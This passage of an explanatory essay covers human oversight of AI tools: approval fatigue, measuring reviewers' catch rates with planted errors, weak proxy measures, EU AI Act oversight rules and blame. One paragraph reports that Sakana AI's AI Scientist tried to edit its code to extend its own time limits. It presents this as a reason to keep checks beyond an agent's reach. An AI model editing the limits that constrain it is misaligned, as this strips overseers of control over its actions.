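Automated tests do not depend on anyone's attention. Suppose software compares every declaration with the firm's product records and catches 14 of the 20 errors. A reviewer who finds 60 percent of errors would miss eight without the software, but only about two of the six that remain with it. If the reviewer relaxes because of the software and finds only 20 percent of those six, about five get through. A test can therefore help even if people trust it too much, unless the errors it misses are the most harmful ones.

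A test has to be independent of the work it checks. If a coding agent misunderstands the refund rules and then writes its own tests, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding. An agent may also be able to change the limits meant to control it. Passi and Singh describe how Sakana AI's research system, the AI Scientist, exceeded time limits on its experiments during testing and tried to edit the code to extend the limits instead of making the experiments faster. Developers should keep tests and limits where the agent cannot edit them.

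Asking people for fewer, larger decisions could reduce approval fatigue. A developer who spends ten seconds on each of 100 requests could instead spend more than three minutes on each of five. The evidence that this catches more errors is indirect. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, but nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were bad. In Yan's experiment, standing rules reduced the number of requests, but people stopped fewer of the unwanted actions. The study by Ghosh and colleagues shows that reviewing a plan is not easy either.

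The timing of human decisions probably matters as much as their number. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction to slow people down so that they think. The best places for it are just before steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. The agent can do the reversible work in between without approval, although errors may then build up before anyone checks.

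### Measuring a catch rate with planted errors

None of these remedies is reliable enough for an employer to assume it has worked. The employer can test a remedy by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch.

The best-known example is in airport security, where software called threat image projection has, since about 2000, inserted pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. The screener has to report the threat as if it were real. The software then tells the screener that it added the picture, or that they missed one. The airport can measure what share of the inserted threats screeners catch. Screeners get feedback that real bombs are too rare to provide, and they see threats often enough to keep expecting them.

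The customs firm could run a similar test. An expert takes 40 correct declarations, puts one realistic error in each, and mixes them into several weeks of ordinary work. Reviewers know that the firm runs such tests but not which declarations contain planted errors. The firm keeps a list of these declarations so that no planted error reaches the customs office, and afterwards tells reviewers what they missed. It also counts how many correct declarations they reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors.

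Suppose reviewers catch 24 of the 40, or 60 percent. A sample this small leaves considerable uncertainty, which the firm can estimate with a formula called the Wilson interval. If *h* is the measured catch rate, *n* the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, the limits are

[*h* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *h* = 0.6 and *n* = 40, the interval runs from roughly 45 to 74 percent. If 1,000 declarations contain 20 real errors, the best estimate is that about 8 will pass, but across the interval the average ranges from about 5 to 11.

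At $40 a check, reviewing the 40 planted declarations costs $1,600. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side would take around 370 declarations and cost the firm nearly $15,000. A small test can still reveal a very low catch rate, but it can't show whether a modest change helped. If reviewers caught 24 of 40 before a change and 30 of 40 after it, the difference could easily be due to chance.

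The firm can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors the tool makes, as in the earlier example of the auditor. Software engineers have long planted faults in programs to estimate how many real ones remain, a method called error seeding.

### When planted errors are too easy

These estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Often they are easier, because people who invent errors tend to think of obvious ones, such as a price with an extra zero. Suppose the firm's 40 planted errors were of two kinds:

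| Kind of error | Planted | Caught | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price | 20 | 18 (90%) | 25% |
| Wrong tariff code | 20 | 6 (30%) | 75% |

The overall result is still 24 out of 40. But most real errors are wrong tariff codes, so the expected catch rate in ordinary work is (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.3) = 0.45. About 11 of the 20 real errors would then pass, not 8. The breakdown also shows the firm that reviewers need help with tariff codes.

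A firm can make its planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes that the tool has made before. This still leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed, which may be the hardest to find. An expert may discover some of them by redoing a random sample of the work without seeing the tool's version. Until the firm has done this, it should treat the planted-error result as an optimistic estimate.

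Planting errors also raises the error rate. Adding 40 faulty declarations to a batch of 1,000 that already contains 20 raises the share of faulty ones from 2 to almost 6 percent. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so a short test may overstate how well reviewers do in an ordinary week. A permanent program avoids this because the higher rate becomes part of the normal job.

Finally, a planted error tests only the step where it enters. Threat images measure how well screeners read X-rays, but weapons can get through a checkpoint in other ways. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. In one test, a screener searched an investigator by hand and missed a fake bomb taped to his back. Similarly, a command planted among an AI agent's approval requests tests whether people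 read the requests, but not whether they would notice damage from a command that never required approval.

### Why easier measures fall short

Employers often look at approval rates, the time reviewers spend or how confident they feel, because these figures take almost no effort to collect. But a reviewer who rejects 20 of 1,000 declarations has a 98 percent approval rate whether those 20 were the only ones with errors or were all correct.

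Review time can reveal skipped checks, because nobody can review a 40-page contract in 20 seconds. But a long review time doesn't show that someone checked the contract properly. A person who keeps it open for an hour may be reading the wrong parts, comparing it with the AI's own summary, or doing something else. If managers reward long reviews, they will probably get longer reviews whether or not the catch rate rises.

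Reviewers' stated confidence is no better at showing whether they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most of the programmers who missed silent defects were confident that their code was right, and in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, wrong decisions sometimes increased people's confidence. A manager can use all three measures to decide where to investigate, for example when a reviewer suddenly starts taking half as long. But the manager needs planted errors or an independent recheck to find out what the reviewer misses.

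### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system. Under a separate article, organizations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

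Under the EU AI Act, when a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that this is the only case where the law sets a number of people, and that it makes exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

These rules do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the law, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. Only one, on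 quality management, had appeared by October, so companies still have no official standard for showing that their oversight works.

According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), such tests are likely to range from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight is effective. The two could give very different results. Suppose an AI tool ranks 500 job applicants a day, and one recruiter can change any ranking. The recruiter has had a lesson on automation bias and has a stop button, so the company could pass a checklist. But in an eight-hour day the recruiter has less than a minute per applicant. A trial would add well-qualified applicants whom the tool has wrongly ranked low, and count how many the recruiter moves up. If the recruiter moves up only 2 out of 40, the oversight is mostly ineffective.

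Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for this standard, since a general instruction to verify an aid's advice made little difference in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues.

### Who takes the blame

Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Such policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use. Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and let the public review both before going ahead.

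Much of the evidence on complacency and automation bias supports Green's premise, but it does not show that oversight is always useless. People who approved each action in Yan's experiment stopped about 60 percent of the unwanted ones. Whether that is good enough depends on the harm the other 40 percent could do. Green's proposal deals with this better than always requiring oversight or dismissing it entirely, because it requires the agency to measure what its own overseers can do. Measuring this takes time, however, and the delay could keep a useful system from people who need it.

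Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. This is usually the person nearest to the machine when it fails. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France 447, where public attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had shaped their job.

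Passi and Singh apply the idea to people who use AI agents. A user who clicks "approve" on a command they could not understand is easy to blame, because the log contains their name and not the designer's. But the nearest person does not always take all the blame. In the Florida Autopilot case, the jury assigned a third of it to Tesla. Elish's examples show how misplaced blame can arise, but they don't establish how often it does.

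Removing the human overseer and holding only the company responsible would be more honest if the overseer catches almost nothing. Otherwise it gives up a useful safeguard, because a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors still stops 12 of 20. People can also respond to situations that nobody tested for, and Gaube and colleagues include judgments about justice and fairness in the overseer's work. A rejected job applicant needs someone who can reconsider the decision and has the authority to change it.

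Keeping a responsible person is therefore worthwhile, but that person should have power over how the checking is set up. A recruiter with 500 applicants a day can answer for ignoring an obvious mistake, but the manager who set the workload, chose the tool and saw the test results should answer for the workload. Managers also shouldn't punish individual reviewers based on a single planted-error test, since with 40 errors the confidence interval is almost 30 percentage points wide.

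### A checklist for judging supervision

Someone judging a supervision arrangement can ask these questions in order, and should fix any problem before moving on to the next:

1. Which errors would do serious harm, and which of them is the supervisor supposed to catch?
2. Can the supervisor check for those errors using something other than the AI's own account of its work?
3. Does the supervisor know enough to recognize the errors, and have enough time for each item?
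4. Can the supervisor stop or reverse the action before it does harm, without being penalized for the delay?
5. What share of realistic planted errors does the supervisor catch, for each kind of error, and how much good work do they reject?
6. At that catch rate, how many real errors will get through, and is that number acceptable?
7. Who will repeat the measurement after an update or a change in workload, and do they have the authority to suspend the system if the result is bad?
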